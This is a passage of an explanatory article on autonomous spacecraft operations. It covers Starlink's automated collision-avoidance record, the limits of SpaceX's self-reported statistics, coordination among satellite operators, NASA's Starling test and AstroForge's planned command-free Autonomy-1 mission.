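A case from late 2025 shows how quickly the system can respond. Five hours before a Starlink satellite was due to pass another company's satellite, the two were expected to pass about 9,000 metres apart. The other satellite, whose operator was not sharing predictions of its path, then manoeuvred, and the expected distance fell to about 60 metres. Stargaze detected the change and the platform issued new warnings. Within an hour of the detection, the Starlink satellite planned a manoeuvre that SpaceX says reduced the risk to zero.

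SpaceX argues that the response might have failed if it had required human approval. That is possible, but the satellite responded with about four hours left, enough time for an alert control room to review one manoeuvre. The number of manoeuvres is a better argument for autonomy than the urgency of this one.

### What 207,152 manoeuvres prove

In 22 cases during the six months, a satellite did not reduce the risk as intended. Six involved the first generation and 16 the second. SpaceX gives these causes:

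| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Inconsistent radar tracking of the other object | 12 |
| Newly launched objects without adequate screening or predictions | 5 |
| Outage of Space-Track, a website that distributes collision warnings | 3 |
| Another satellite that manoeuvred, with inaccurate or missing predictions | 2 |

That is about one case for every 9,400 manoeuvres. SpaceX attributes none of the cases to a wrong decision by its software. As in the Hitomi and Schiaparelli accidents, the software depended on information that was wrong, late or missing. But SpaceX compiled and classified the cases itself, and few other operators have to publish comparable figures.

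The report mentions no collisions, but six months without one would be weak evidence that the system works. If every manoeuvre had responded to a risk of exactly 3 in 10 million, the expected number of collisions without any manoeuvres would have been only 0.06. If the average risk had been 1 in 100,000, it would have been about two. The report doesn't give the average, so readers can't use it to calculate how many collisions the system prevented. The low rate at which satellites failed to reach the intended level of risk is better evidence.

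Even that evidence isn't equivalent to 207,152 independent trials. The satellites presumably share much of their software, so one bad update could affect thousands of them on the same day. A long record with one version is also weak evidence about the next. SpaceX could reduce the risk by sending each update to a few satellites first and then to more in steps, as a project would with a new planner.

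The record is also hard to apply to other kinds of autonomy. At Starlink's threshold, only about one approach in 3.3 million would end in a collision, so nearly every manoeuvre at that level responds to a false alarm. SpaceX can accept this because a small change of orbit uses little propellant and the satellite can manoeuvre again later. A lander that released its parachute at an equally low probability of danger would almost always destroy itself when there was no real danger.

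### What other operators need

A manoeuvre that is easy for SpaceX can still cause trouble for other operators, because it makes their predictions of the satellite's path out of date. If two satellites both move to avoid each other, they could end up closer together. Other operators therefore need to know the satellite's predicted path, how uncertain that prediction is and which satellite is supposed to move.

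SpaceX says it updates and publishes Starlink's predicted paths every hour. Outsiders can therefore test the company's reliability by comparing the predictions with later tracking. Such a comparison would be better grounds for trust than SpaceX's own count of successes.

The uncertainty that operators state for their predictions also needs checking. In its report to the Commission, SpaceX complains that some operators publish physically impossible paths or claim too much precision. If an operator claims to know a satellite's position to within 100 metres when the real error is a kilometre, the calculated chance of a collision can be far too low, and an autonomous satellite may not manoeuvre when it should. SpaceX wants regulators to assess the quality of these predictions. If they did so for every operator, including SpaceX, operators could have better grounds for relying on each other's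 predictions.

Agreements about which satellite moves can include a backup. When another satellite passes through Starlink's orbits, its operator usually takes responsibility for avoiding a collision well in advance, and SpaceX takes over near closest approach. If the first manoeuvre fails or only partly works, the Starlink satellite can still move. Outside such agreements, other satellites moved out of the way of Starlink satellites fewer than 20 times in the six months.

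NASA tested a more automatic arrangement with Starling, a group of four small satellites. NASA and SpaceX designed a service through which operators submit predicted paths, receive warnings and accept responsibility for moving. In the test, Starling accepted responsibility, then planned and carried out a manoeuvre by itself to avoid a Starlink satellite. Operators normally arrange such manoeuvres through calls and emails, and planning and carrying one out can take several days. Nathan Benz, the project manager, said that some manoeuvres turn out to be unnecessary, which operators would have known if they could have waited. A faster system can wait longer before deciding, so it can avoid some needless manoeuvres as well as respond to late warnings.

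Other operators also need to know when a satellite can no longer move. SpaceX lists one first-generation satellite, STARLINK-34343, as out of contact after a suspected hardware failure on 29 March 2026. An operator who did not know this could wrongly rely on SpaceX's promise that the satellite would give way.

### A mission without commands

AstroForge, an asteroid-mining company, plans to launch a spacecraft called Autonomy-1 in 2027. After separating from the rocket, it is supposed to complete its whole mission without any commands from the ground (Wall, 2026, *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*). DART also flew without ground commands, but it collided with its target.

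AstroForge has little flight experience to build on. According to the space news outlet Payload, it lost its first interplanetary spacecraft, Odin, in February 2025, about 850,000 kilometres from Earth, after the solar array deployment system failed and left the spacecraft without power. Better decision-making software might not have saved it.

A spacecraft can fly without commands and still be able to receive them. If AstroForge keeps a working command link to Autonomy-1 and never needs it, the mission will show as much about the software as it would if the spacecraft had no receiver, and operators will have had the option to step in.
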